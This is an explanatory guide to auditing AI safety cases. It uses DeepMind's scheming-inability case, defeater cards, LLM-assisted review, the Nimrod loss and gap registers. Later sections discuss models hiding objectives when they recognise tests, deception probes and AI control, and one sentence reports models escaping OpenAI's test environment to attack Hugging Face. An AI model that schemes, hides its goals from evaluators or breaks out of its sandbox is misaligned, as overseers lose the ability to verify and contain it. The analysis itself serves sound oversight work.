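*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows what reviewers can find with the Assurance 2.0 method in a real AI case. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. DeepMind had argued that a model can't do severe harm by scheming unless it has both the stealth of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, so DeepMind concluded that it couldn't do such harm.

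Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, a total of four person-months. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. They then worked together to check its scope, draw a model of the system, identify ways the system could cause harm, and look for counter-examples. Two of them went through the argument element by element, taking one branch each and then criticising each other's work. Finally, the team wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion.

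Some of the largest gaps were in the definitions. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included any single incident with losses above $1 billion. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, memory and safeguards. Nor could they tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's employees, who number about 185,000.

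The reviewers also disputed the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth. DeepMind based this on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike example is strong, since a single change got past ordinary checks and estimated losses in Britain alone reached $2 billion. The Knight Capital example is weaker, since the loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold. Neither accident involved sabotage, but a model could deliberately cause harm in the same way.

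Two reviewers used probability theory to measure how strongly the test results supported the claims. They found the exercise useful for thinking about the evidence, but the figures themselves didn't help much.

### Recording objections on Defeater Cards

A defeater recorded only as a line in a spreadsheet means little to an auditor two years later. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 papers to set out 16 criteria for a more useful record, grouped into five themes: where the defeater came from, whether outsiders can check the process, why the defeater matters and where it applies, how good the proposed fix is, and what people argued during the process. The resulting card has a line of reference data and six questions.

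Here is a card for the email company, where staff may approve the agent's drafts on their phones:

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference data | D-07, version 1; evidence-based; 12 November 2026; open |
| What? | Challenges claim 3.2, "reviewers notice another customer's data in a draft". The phone app cuts off drafts after 20 lines. An auditor found this while following one message through the system. |
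| Why? | The claim assumes that reviewers see the whole draft, and every test used a desktop screen. Severity is high because order details usually come last. |
| Who? | An internal auditor and a complaints supervisor; no automated tools |
| When? | Since September 2026, whenever someone approves a draft of more than 20 lines by phone |
| Where? | The phone version of the approval app; about a third of all approvals |
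| How? | Disable the approve button until the reviewer reaches the end, then repeat the test on phones. People can scroll without reading, so some risk remains. Review again if the app changes. |

The "why" entry is the most useful because it records an assumption that nobody had written down, so the next auditor will know what to check if the company later introduces tablets.

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on a small drone and on a program made of DNA molecules, and published 12 more cards for seven other systems. Their drone card shows that filling in every field doesn't guarantee good reasoning. They report that evasive manoeuvres came more than 1.5 seconds late and treat this as breaking a 2-second limit. That follows only if some delays were longer than 2 seconds. They trace the problem to radar clutter, partly blocked views and badly calibrated sensors, but their fix only stops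 the camera from pointing too close to the sun. A reviewer can still see these problems because the card lists the cause, evidence and fix side by side.

Nobody has yet studied how other people use the cards, so it isn't known whether they help auditors find more gaps or just add paperwork. The cards also can't stop a team from padding its list with trivial objections, which Gohar and colleagues count as "defeater hacking". An auditor can check for this by asking the team which defeater came closest to stopping the release. If nobody can name one, the list probably contains only defeaters that were easy to answer.

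Looking for defeaters can expose faulty reasoning, undefined terms and hidden assumptions, but it can't show whether the documents are true. The reviewers of DeepMind's case worked mainly from published papers and had little contact with the company. They never learned whether the case played any part in the decision to release Gemini 2.5 or was just a research exercise, and they couldn't find out whether DeepMind had unpublished hazard analyses.

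### Comparing the case with the running system

A reviewer with access to the system can compare it with what the case describes.

A program can **compare the settings** in the case with a fresh export from the live system and list every difference. The export has to cover everything that can handle a real message. For example, the email software might switch to an older, cheaper model whenever the main one is slow. The case doesn't mention the older model because the developers think of it as a backup, but that model may write 4 per cent of the replies. Some of the 22 hazards with current tests would then have no current test that covers those replies.

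A reviewer can find gaps by repeating a control. For example, to test whether staff notice personal data in drafts, the reviewer can plant 50 drafts containing another customer's details in the normal queue and block them from being sent. The staff on duty know that such tests happen but not when. If they stop 41 of the 50, the control's estimated success rate is 82 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 69 to 90 per cent. If the author assumed 95 per cent, the claims that depend on that rate need new figures, even though every document in the case was in order.

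**Sampling decisions.** In the earlier example, three of the company's 60 releases went live without approval in time. A reviewer who picked ten releases at random would have a 57 per cent chance of missing all three, and would need to pick 38 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A script should therefore check all 60, and the reviewer should use sampling for questions that need human judgement, such as whether the director should have approved a release at all. The reviewer can pick some releases at random and add suspicious ones, such as those approved in under a minute or late on a Friday.

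The reviewer should interview the people who operate the system before their managers, who may know only the official procedure. It helps to ask about specifics, such as the last draft they rejected, what they do when 200 messages are waiting, and which alerts they ignore. If someone says the team approves drafts in batches on Monday mornings, the reviewer can check this against the logs.

Interviewing the person who signs the case matters even more if a language model helped write it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out that a good safety case was once evidence that its writers understood the system, but AI can now produce a coherent document that nobody understands. They propose testing whether decision-makers can explain the case, reason with it, predict what would happen in new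 circumstances, challenge it and revise it. For instance, the reviewer could ask the operations director which claims would fail if the supplier replaced the model tonight. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests for a fictional robotics company but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

Comparing the case with the running system catches undocumented changes, controls that staff skip, and claims that were never true. It rarely catches a hazard that hasn't happened yet. Each export shows only one moment, so the reviewer should repeat the comparison on days the developers don't know in advance. This also requires the company's cooperation, which outside reviewers often don't get.

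### Review by language models

A language model can read a 500-page case in minutes and suggest objections to every claim. Gohar and Lutz (2024) were among the first to try this, in *CoDefeater*. In tests on two systems, their models found defeaters that experts already knew about and plausible new ones.

In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), reviewers assessed 171 model-generated defeaters for two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. About 52 per cent were specific about what the problem was, where it lay and why it mattered. About 5 per cent were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing an assurance case and adopted about 32 per cent of its suggestions. Around 30 per cent of the defeaters came only from the model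 and 23 per cent only from the people.

The false alarm rate therefore lies between 5 and 68 per cent, depending on what counts as false. A practitioner may reject a suggestion because it is wrong, trivial or already dealt with in the case, and these are different failings. The practitioners would have missed a substantial share of the defeaters without the model, but nobody knows how many real flaws both they and the model missed.

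Viger argues that the risk from a model inventing problems is low because an invented problem creates false doubt rather than false confidence. This is true of each suggestion alone, but a team that has worked through 171 objections may feel that it has thought of everything and stop looking.

Counting the good defeaters a model produces is difficult partly because experts don't agree on what makes a defeater good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed the scores that two experts had given to Viger's defeaters. They measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The experts agreed on whether a defeater gave a good reason for 42 of the 75 cruise control defeaters, slightly fewer than chance would predict.

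Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 means no mistakes. But they trained it only on the defeaters that both experts had scored alike, which are probably the easier ones. The scores were also lopsided, with one expert giving 55 of those 75 reasons the top mark. The program may be consistent, but it learned from judgments that two people shared and that may have been wrong.

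Yu and colleagues used four language models to review whole cases. Each model reviewed four small cases against four criteria, with three styles of prompt and five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews. With detailed prompts, most reviews were informative. DeepSeek-R1, for example, found that nothing supported the claim that an infusion pump's design dealt with overdoses. But the models also referred to parts of the cases that didn't exist, and failed to list all the duplicate labels when prompted to. An ordinary program would find every duplicate, so there is no reason to use a language model for that check.

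The models also disagreed with one another about as much as chance would predict. Yu and colleagues couldn't calculate hit rates or false alarm rates because the four cases had no answer key. One person rated all the reviews. The newest model was from May 2025, and today's models are much more capable, so these results probably understate what a current model can do.

Graydon and Lehman (2025), two safety engineers at NASA, are more sceptical. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* surveyed 14 works and concluded that none had shown these uses to work. Several had tested whether a model could reproduce defeaters from published examples, but the model might have seen those examples in training, and they were much simpler than real cases. Nobody had studied how well people supervise the output. Graydon and Lehman suggest that a checklist of common defeaters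 might help human reviewers just as much, but nobody has compared the two. Better models weaken the objection about simple examples but not the one about supervision, since people tend to check a tool less carefully as it improves.

A language model can also translate claims into formal logic, and a conventional program can then check whether they contradict each other. The Clarissa software for *Assurance 2.0* can do this. The logical check is reliable, but somebody still has to confirm that each translation means the same as the original sentence.

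The practitioners in Viger's study found the model most useful as a check after their own first pass. That order makes sense because people who see the model's list first may not think much beyond it.

A company can also measure the rates missing from the studies by planting known flaws in a copy of its own case. Suppose it plants 20 and the model flags 60 passages, including 14 of the planted flaws, for a hit rate of 70 per cent. Reviewers then read the other 46 passages and find ten real, unplanted flaws, leaving 36 false alarms. At five minutes each, the false alarms take three hours to check, which is worthwhile for finding ten real flaws. Running the same test on human reviewers would show whether the model finds flaws that they miss.

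## How to tell missing documentation from architectural failure

Six of the 40 hazards in the email company's log had no control listed. Suppose the reviewer asks the developers about each one. For two of them, a developer shows the reviewer a filter that has been running in the software for a year but that nobody had added to the log. For the other four, the developers have no control to show. All six had the same blank in the trace, but updating the log would fix only the two that already have a control.

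### Five kinds of finding

A reviewer can sort findings by what it would take to settle them:

| Finding | What is wrong | Deciding question | Example from the email company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation gap | A control or fact is real, but its record is absent, out of date or unclear | Would an existing record settle it, or an accurate description of what is already there? | A working filter is missing from the hazard log |
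| Evidence gap | Nobody has made the test or observation that the claim needs | Would a new test settle it? | Nobody has tried the agent on messages in Polish |
| Argument gap | The records exist but don't support the claim | Would better reasoning or a narrower claim settle it? | The author cites tests of the filter to show that staff read drafts carefully |
| Operating failure | People or software don't carry out a well-designed control as designed | Would carrying it out as designed settle it? | The director approves releases without opening the test results |
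| Architectural failure | The system or organisation as built can't deliver the property claimed | Would only a change to the system or to people's powers settle it? | Developers can edit the agent's instructions without approval |

No standard contains this list, which is a synthesis based on the distinction auditors make between a control's design and its operation. Under the American auditing standard in O'Reilly's *AU-C 265 Communicating Internal Control Related Matters Identified in an Audit*, a design is deficient if a necessary control is missing, or if a control would not meet its objective "even if the control operates as designed". The last two rows of the table apply that distinction to AI systems. The first three rows cover faults in the case itself, where the system may be sound.

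Guidance from the North Carolina State Treasurer uses dual authorisation of large payments as an example of a well-designed control that can fail in operation. It fails that way if one manager signs for both because the other is at lunch. But if the payment software accepts two approvals from the same login, the fault is in the design, and more careful managers would not fix it.

Two thought experiments help with doubtful findings. In the first, the auditor imagines having a complete and truthful record of the system. If the record would confirm the claim, the company has a documentation gap if somebody has already made the necessary observation, and an evidence gap if nobody has. If the record would show that the claim is false, the fault lies in the system or how people run it. In the second, the auditor imagines that everyone followed the written procedures exactly for a month. If the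 same harm could still happen by the same route, the failure is architectural.

"Architectural" describes the kind of change needed, not its size. Removing the developers' permission to edit instructions is an architectural change that might take ten minutes, whereas getting tired staff to read every draft properly is an operational change that might take a year.

"Evidence gap" is often a provisional label, because running the missing test may either uncover a more serious problem or confirm the claim. A conclusion can be sound even when the evidence offered for it is inadequate, as METR, an independent evaluator, found when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reporting. The PCAOB notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than to conclude that it is. If a filter is claimed to stop every leak, one leaked address disproves the claim, even if the filter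 has blocked a hundred others.

### Hard cases

The developer's word doesn't show that the undocumented filter works, so even this seemingly easy finding needs a test. If the reviewer sends the filter 40 test drafts containing bank details and it blocks them all, that closes a small evidence gap and leaves only the documentation gap. The documentation gap still matters because an engineer tidying the code next spring may find a rule that nobody can explain and delete it. The test supports the claim that the filter works today, but whether it keeps working depends on somebody knowing it is there.

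A second company names its head of risk as the person who must approve each release, but the deployment software doesn't check for an approval. Golovko, an AI architect at Siemens, writes in *Architectural Accountability for AI* that when a deadline approaches, the software tends to run anyway and the model goes live without the sign-off. Golovko recommends that the software refuse to release anything without a machine-readable approval, and that the organisation give the named person real power to stop a release. If a company makes only the first change, the head of risk's manager may still order them to approve the release.

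Auditors might classify this case differently, because the PCAOB standard treats a lack of authority as a problem with a control's operation. That classification fits if the company has given someone the authority but the wrong person was on duty. If nobody below the chief executive can stop a release, following the procedure won't help, so the finding is an architectural failure. A document may be part of the fix, since a signed delegation can change who holds the authority. It counts as a change to the organisation only if managers obey it, which the auditor can check by asking what happened the last time the approver refused a release.

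Missing logs are easy to misclassify because what is missing is a record. Golovko imagines a regulator asking a lender about a loan that its AI system helped to refuse six months earlier. Why did the applicant fail at that threshold, when did the model's behaviour change, and who approved the change? The answer depends on why the lender has no log to show:

- If the log exists on a server that the compliance team didn't know about, this is a documentation gap.
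- If the system was built to write a log and an administrator switched it off to save storage, this is an operating failure.
- If nobody ever built the logging, this is an architectural failure, even if the design document specifies the logs in detail.

In the second and third versions, the lender can start logging today but can't recover the missing records of past decisions. Running the old application through the current model would show what the system does now, and rerunning it through the old model would require the exact inputs and threshold used that day. The log was itself the control, because no one could check or contest a decision without it. The lender therefore has to withdraw its claim that every decision is traceable, or limit it to decisions made after logging began.

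A supplier that changes its model without notice can cause three findings at once. Suppose the email company's case names version 4.2, and the company learns that the supplier replaced that model three weeks ago. The system description is out of date, which is a documentation gap. Every accuracy test measured the old model, which leaves an evidence gap. And if the case claims that the company tests each model before customers receive its replies, there is also an architectural failure, because the company cannot detect a model change or hold it back for testing. As Golovko points out, a written limit on how far accuracy may fall doesn't help unless software monitors for the fall.

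Correcting only the version number would be the worst response, because the index would then attribute the old model's test results to the new one, making the case less accurate than before. The reviewer should label each claim rather than each event, because one event can affect several claims and each may need a different repair.

Isolation is another property that a description can't supply. Whatever OpenAI had written about its July 2026 test environment, models hacked their way out of it and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*).

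### The Nimrod, from design to sign-off

The Nimrod fire involved all five kinds of finding. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the official review of October 2009, traced the fire to design flaws introduced at three stages. In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted a "cross-feed" duct. According to SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, the duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. In about 1979, British Aerospace added a cooling system that drew on the same duct, and in about 1989 it fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment.

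The result was a pipe at about 400 degrees in the bottom of the fuselage, where fuel could reach it. An engineer who examined only the duct, the cooling system or the refuelling equipment could have missed the danger. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Zonal Hazard Analysis* guidance warns that a system that is fairly low-risk by itself may create new hazards when installed next to another. The head of the ministry's Nimrod team later told the inquest that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw", Army Technology reported.

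Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, described the flight of aircraft XV230. Within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling, the crew received a fire warning and a smoke warning almost together. Within another minute the cabin had lost pressure. The pilots turned for Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first fire warning a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

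The fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling. According to *MASSC Issue 3*, the UK Military Aviation Authority's manual on aircraft safety cases, it probably escaped through a relief valve in front of the bay that contained the duct. From there it could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through joints. The valve and the duct were both working as designed, and according to the manual it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft had broken. An inspector could have examined every component that morning and accurately reported no faults, without preventing the fire.

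BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the safety case between 2001 and 2004, and the ministry's Nimrod team did the third. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the duct, was both "Open" and "Unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately kept the number of unfinished hazards from its customer and gave the impression at handover meetings that the task was complete. QinetiQ, the defence technology company acting as independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable".

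The case also contained plain errors of fact, which the manual sets out. Sorting them shows how little each correction would have achieved alone:

| What was wrong | Kind of finding | Result of correcting only this |
|---|---|---|
| The case stated that the crew used the duct only when starting engines, but it was in use throughout flight | Documentation gap | An accurate description of a hot pipe |
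| Nobody had properly assessed H73 | Evidence gap | A better estimate of the fire risk |
| The case cited service data for a claim that leaks were improbable, but the data showed frequent leaks | Argument gap | A withdrawn claim |
| The independent adviser signed without reading the reports | Operating failure | An objection in the file |
| The case relied on fire detection and suppression that the bay didn't have | Architectural failure, hidden by a false record | If only the record changed, a true statement that nothing would detect or put out a fire there |
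| Fuel could reach a 400-degree pipe | Architectural failure | No fuel on the pipe |

The false claim about fire suppression did more harm than a blank entry would have. A blank might have prompted a question, but a reader who believed the bay had fire suppression had less reason to ask how a fire might start.

The case greatly underestimated leaks, putting the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. By 2006, the Nimrod fleet was having about one a fortnight. If the estimate was a rate per aircraft, 26 leaks a year would require 26 million flying hours, equivalent to nearly 3,000 Nimrods flying day and night. Maintenance staff could easily have corrected the figure. But according to UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, a copy of one of the review's chapters, the ministry wasn't following the trend in leaks and hadn't analysed past failures of the ducts.

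Nearly everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, but much of that record was weak evidence because the aircraft and its use had changed. The permanent refuelling equipment had existed for only about half of that time, and the heavy flying over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan began in the late 1990s. Tests of a language model's previous version are weak evidence about the current version for the same reason.

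Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case written with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss, because people would have "identified and dealt with" the fire risks. Even a perfect description of the fault would not have kept the next overflow out of the duct. Somebody also had to change the aircraft or the way the air force used it, for instance by shutting off the duct in flight or by stopping refuelling in the air. The manual states more generally that a safety case doesn't reduce a risk until people act on its findings.

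The aircraft and the organisation that looked after it were two systems, and both had failed. The safety case was the best chance of finding the fault, so calling it the real failure is right about the ministry, whose team ignored its own safety management plan. Better reviewing would have corrected the organisation's failure, but the aircraft would still have needed engineering work or a restriction on flying.

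### When no available test can settle the claim

An inspector could have found the Nimrod's fault by looking in the bay, but outsiders may currently have no way to inspect some properties of AI models. Seth and Sankarapu argue this about hidden objectives, which are goals that a model has but doesn't reveal, in their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. A behavioural test records only what a model does, so a model that conceals a hidden objective whenever it recognises a test produces the same record as a model without one.

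If a deceptive model would certainly pass the test, an author who starts 50 per cent confident that the model has no hidden objective should still be 50 per cent confident after any number of passes.

Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a model has an ability, or for putting limits on its bias. They object to using the same tests to show the absence of deception or hidden objectives. They call a safety claim "fragile", though not necessarily false, if outsiders can't reproduce the check behind it or if the evidence is of a kind that can't support the conclusion.

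The governance part of their paper is weaker. They compared 21 laws, guidelines and other documents with the access outside evaluators usually get, and discussed seven in detail. In none of the seven did the access match everything the document seemed to assume. But they checked only four of the 21 against the legal text, and deciding what a law assumes takes some interpretation. They rate California's SB 53 as the worst mismatch of the seven, yet a company can comply with that law without claiming that its model has no hidden objective. The problem arises for a developer that makes the claim anyway, as it must in any safety case based on the model's good intentions.

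If an assurance case claims that a model has no hidden objective but can't show it, the case has an evidence gap. The gap is unusual because the people who need the evidence don't know how to get it. Calling it an architectural failure would assume that the model is flawed, when the model may be sound and nobody can check. If the author treats a clean set of tests as proof that no hidden objective exists, the case also has an argument gap.

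The answer changes if the claim is about the organisation. A developer might say that it verifies the absence of hidden objectives before every release. If it has only behavioural tests, the failure is architectural, because its review process as built can't verify this however well the testers work. The same applies to an outside auditor who promises such a check without access to the model's internals. Fixing that would require changing the auditor's powers, though even this might not be enough.

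Seth and Sankarapu's argument holds strictly only for a deceptive model that never gives itself away. Suppose an author starts out 50 per cent confident that a model is not deceptive, and the model then passes 300 independent tests. If a deceptive model would slip in 1 per cent of tests, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all, so the clean record would raise the author's confidence to about 95 per cent. If it would slip only once in 10,000 tests, it would pass them all 97 per cent of the time, and the author's confidence would barely reach 51 per cent. A clean record can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the slip rate, which nobody can measure in a model whose deception nobody has detected. "Cannot verify" is slightly too strong, but an author who relies on the tests has to assume a slip rate and defend it.

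The best reply is to change the claim. Under an approach called AI control, a developer designs safeguards to limit harm whether or not the model is trustworthy. The agent's lack of a mail account is one such safeguard, because it limits harm whatever the agent is trying to achieve, and engineers can attack it to see whether it holds. Seth and Sankarapu accept that control is useful but fairly point out that it works only while the safeguards hold, and that some rules concern the model rather than its surroundings. Still, an author who has to sign a case this year can make a claim about a barrier that a test could show to be false. The author should still say that the question about the model's objectives remains unanswered.

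Seth and Sankarapu would rather look inside the model, using tools such as the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In one set of experiments they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. How useful those rates are depends on how common deception is. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, then among 100,000 responses the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. The researchers who ran the experiments also had access to the model's internals and examples of deception to test the probe on. Most outside evaluators lack that access and have no examples of an objective they haven't discovered.

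The paper proposes a pilot in which a developer supports a claim with three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether the behaviour stops, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat the work in a secure computing environment, using minimum scores set in advance, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. The less demanding parts are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set is not yet feasible for the largest models.

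This would be a real improvement for some claims, but it wouldn't settle the one the paper starts from, that a model has no hidden objective. The pilot accepts only claims that a model reliably does something in a given context, such as refusing to help with biological weapons, and the claim about hidden objectives doesn't have that form. Seth and Sankarapu also think the most serious objection to their proposal is that internal evidence might prove as fragile as behavioural evidence. They hope that each of three methods will reveal errors in the others, and if the methods can't be made reproducible, they want governments to ask for narrower claims. They would substantially revise their view if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone.

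### "If it isn't documented, it wasn't done"

Auditors often quote this maxim, and there are good reasons to use it as a rule of proof. Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence notes that common law gives written evidence more weight than spoken testimony, and that written safety decisions remain available after staff leave. Making a record during the work takes the company little effort, whereas an auditor who arrives a year later may have no way to establish what happened, so it is reasonable for the company to bear the consequences of not keeping one. Without such a rule, a manager could answer any question by claiming, without evidence, that the check is always done.

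The maxim that undocumented work didn't happen is unreliable as a diagnosis, because the significance of a missing record depends on how consistently the company records what it does. Suppose that staff review 90 per cent of releases, and that nobody records a review that didn't happen. If the deployment tool automatically logs 99 per cent of the reviews, a release without an entry has only about an 8 per cent chance of having been reviewed, so the auditor has probably found a skipped review. If staff instead fill in a form by hand and remember to do so for 60 per cent of reviews, the chance is about 78 per cent, and someone probably forgot the form.

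Unlike the maxim, PCAOB auditing standards allow for controls that may leave no documents, such as management's operating style. In a smaller company with informal records, the auditor may question staff and also watch the work, read whatever notes exist or repeat the control. For the undocumented filter, repeating the control means sending test drafts through it.

For some controls, the maxim is literally true. If a release requires a signed approval, an unsigned release had no approval, even if the director read every page and was happy with it. Likewise, if the lender's system didn't record a decision, that decision was never traceable.

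The reverse assumption, that whatever is documented was done, is never stated as openly as the maxim but probably causes more damage. The Nimrod's fire suppression system, for example, was documented. An auditor who fails undocumented work should be equally willing to fail a documented control that nobody can demonstrate. A workable version of the rule would give undocumented work no credit in the case until somebody shows in another way that it was done. Until then, the auditor would describe it as "not shown" rather than "not done".

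### Two expensive mistakes

The first mistake is to write documents for a broken design. This is tempting because writing is cheaper than redesign, annoys fewer people and quickly produces something to show the auditor. Tim Kelly, the York safety engineer, called one result the "apologetic safety case". Its author starts after the design is final, discovers a flaw and has to explain it away by writing "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". Haddon-Cave recalled in 2017 that the Nimrod's manufacturers spent four years on its safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The ministry believed the result, and that did more harm than the expense.

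An AI company might mistake an architectural failure for missing documentation and write a longer approval policy for a head of risk who can't block a release. Each new page lists more duties and makes readers more confident, but the software still releases models without the head of risk's approval. After an accident, the policy would also be evidence that the company knew which control it needed.

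The second mistake is to rebuild a sound design because its records are poor. Suppose an auditor reports "no evidence of an effective filter", and the directors read this as "no effective filter" and order a new one. The company pays for months of engineering to replace a filter that had worked for a year with one whose faults nobody has found yet. Meanwhile, the engineers aren't working on the four hazards that really have no control. It is also wasteful to build a control for a hazard that another control already covers. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider such compensating controls before judging how serious a deficiency is, provided the controls are precise enough to catch the problem.

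A test usually costs far less than either mistake. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its undocumented filter doesn't work. A failure would cost £300,000, a new filter that works £40,000, a thorough test £1,000, and documenting the existing filter almost nothing.

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Write up the filter without testing it | 20% × £300,000 = £60,000 |
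| Replace it without testing it | £40,000 |
| Test it, and replace it only if it fails | £1,000 + 20% × £40,000 = £9,000 |

Even if the test would miss a broken filter one time in four, testing first would cost about £22,000 on average, which is still the cheapest of the three options. Its advantage shrinks as the test gets worse. A test might reveal almost nothing about a hidden objective, so the company can't count on that advantage there and should choose a barrier that works whether or not the model has such an objective.

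The severity of the possible harm should decide what happens while the test is under way. The PCAOB judges a deficiency by what could reasonably go wrong and how large the error could be, not by whether anything has gone wrong yet. By that standard, the Nimrod's duct was not a minor finding, even though it had caused no accident in thirty years. If an untested control is the only thing preventing a serious accident, the company should treat it as broken until the result arrives, even if the file lists it only as an "evidence gap".

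People also have reasons to prefer one label over another. A product team with a launch date will tend to see documentation gaps, because those don't delay the launch, and a consultant who sells redesigns may tend to see architectural failures. The reviewer can make biased labeling harder by writing beside each label the observation that would overturn it. For the filter, the entry might read: "Documentation gap. Becomes an architectural failure if any of 40 drafts containing bank details gets through with the filter running as designed."

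## How to close a gap and keep the case current

After labelling a finding, the company has to repair whatever is wrong and put the repair into the case. Findings often stall because nobody owns them, or because the person who made a repair also declares it a success. This procedure guards against both problems:

1. Record the finding on the day somebody makes it. PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the American standard on auditors' own files, offers a good test of the wording: an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work should be able to see who did what, when, and with what result.
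2. Rate its effect on the main claim by following the links upward from the claim at fault. The main claim may turn out to be false, unsupported, true only for a narrower use, or unaffected.
3. Name one owner, who has the authority to make the repair, and set a date.
4. Choose a remedy that fits the kind of finding. A new record can close a documentation gap but not an architectural failure.
5. Have somebody other than the owner verify the repair, preferably by repeating the check that exposed the fault.
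6. Reissue the case with a new version number and a list of the claims that changed. The risk owner signs again if the residual risk is different.

### The gap register

A gap register tracks these steps, with one row for each gap. The email company's register might contain these three:

| Gap | Claim and effect | Owner and due date | Use while open | Remedy and proof | Verification and reissue |
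|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-01, documentation gap: a working filter is missing from the hazard log | 3.1, "the filter blocks bank details". Main claim unaffected | Lead developer, 30 November | Unrestricted, because the filter blocked all 40 test drafts | Log entry and a note on the filter's history, written 27 November | Internal auditor compared the entry with the code, 30 November. Case 1.4 |
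| G-02, evidence gap: nobody has tested the agent in Polish | 2.3, "fewer than 1 in 100 drafts contain another customer's data". Unsupported for a fifth of customers | Test lead, 4 December | Staff answer Polish messages without the agent | 300 test messages, with a pass mark of no disclosures set in advance. Result: none | Polish-speaking supervisor rechecked all 300 drafts, 3 December. Case 1.5 |
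| G-03, architectural failure: developers can edit the agent's instructions without approval | 4.1, "no change goes live without approval". False | Head of engineering, 4 December | Console locked, instructions frozen | Instructions moved into the deployment tool, and editing rights removed | Internal auditor tried to make unapproved changes from every account, and all failed, 4 December. Case 1.5 |

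If there had been a single disclosure for G-02, the company would have missed the pass mark and had to relabel the gap and look for the cause. Closed rows stay in the register because a later change may reopen them.

### When to narrow or stop use

The "use while open" column is easy to leave out. The Nimrod's log listed the fatal hazard as open, but the aircraft kept flying because an open entry did not restrict its use.

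While a gap is open, the company can't rely on the affected claim and has to check whether the main claim still holds without it. If another tested control covers the same hazard, the system can stay in use until the due date. If the gap affects only some uses, the company can suspend those, as it did with the Polish messages. If the main claim fails and there is no safe part to keep, the company should stop the system, unless the worst likely outcome is minor and easy to reverse. OpenAI similarly plans to pause training runs when a new problem could invalidate its case.

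Permission to keep running should lapse on the due date unless somebody more senior extends it. Otherwise a temporary exception can last for years.

Someone also has to accept the risk in the meantime. American military programmes set the signatory's rank by the severity of the risk. The programme manager may accept a medium or low risk, but only the service's top acquisition official may accept a high one, and a representative of the users must agree to any serious or high risk. An AI company could copy both rules. The operations director might accept the risk of a few clumsy replies, while the chief executive would have to accept a risk of disclosing customers' bank details, with the data protection officer's agreement. None of them can accept a risk that the law forbids. Their signatures also don't mean that the customers, who would suffer the harm, have agreed to the risk.

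### How auditors grade findings

Auditors grade findings by severity, separately from type. In ISO audits, a nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certification bodies, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can add up to a major one. Before granting a certificate, the certification body must verify that the organisation has corrected any major nonconformity, but for a minor one it only has to accept the organisation's plan to correct it.

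American financial auditors use three grades:

- A **deficiency** is a control whose design or operation doesn't let staff prevent or detect errors in the accounts in time.
- A **significant deficiency** is serious enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting.
- A **material weakness** leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error will get through. If even one exists at the end of the year, the auditor must give an adverse opinion on the company's controls.

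The three late approvals among the email company's 60 releases would probably be a minor nonconformity. Gap G-03 would probably be major, because it casts doubt on whether the company controls changes to the agent at all.

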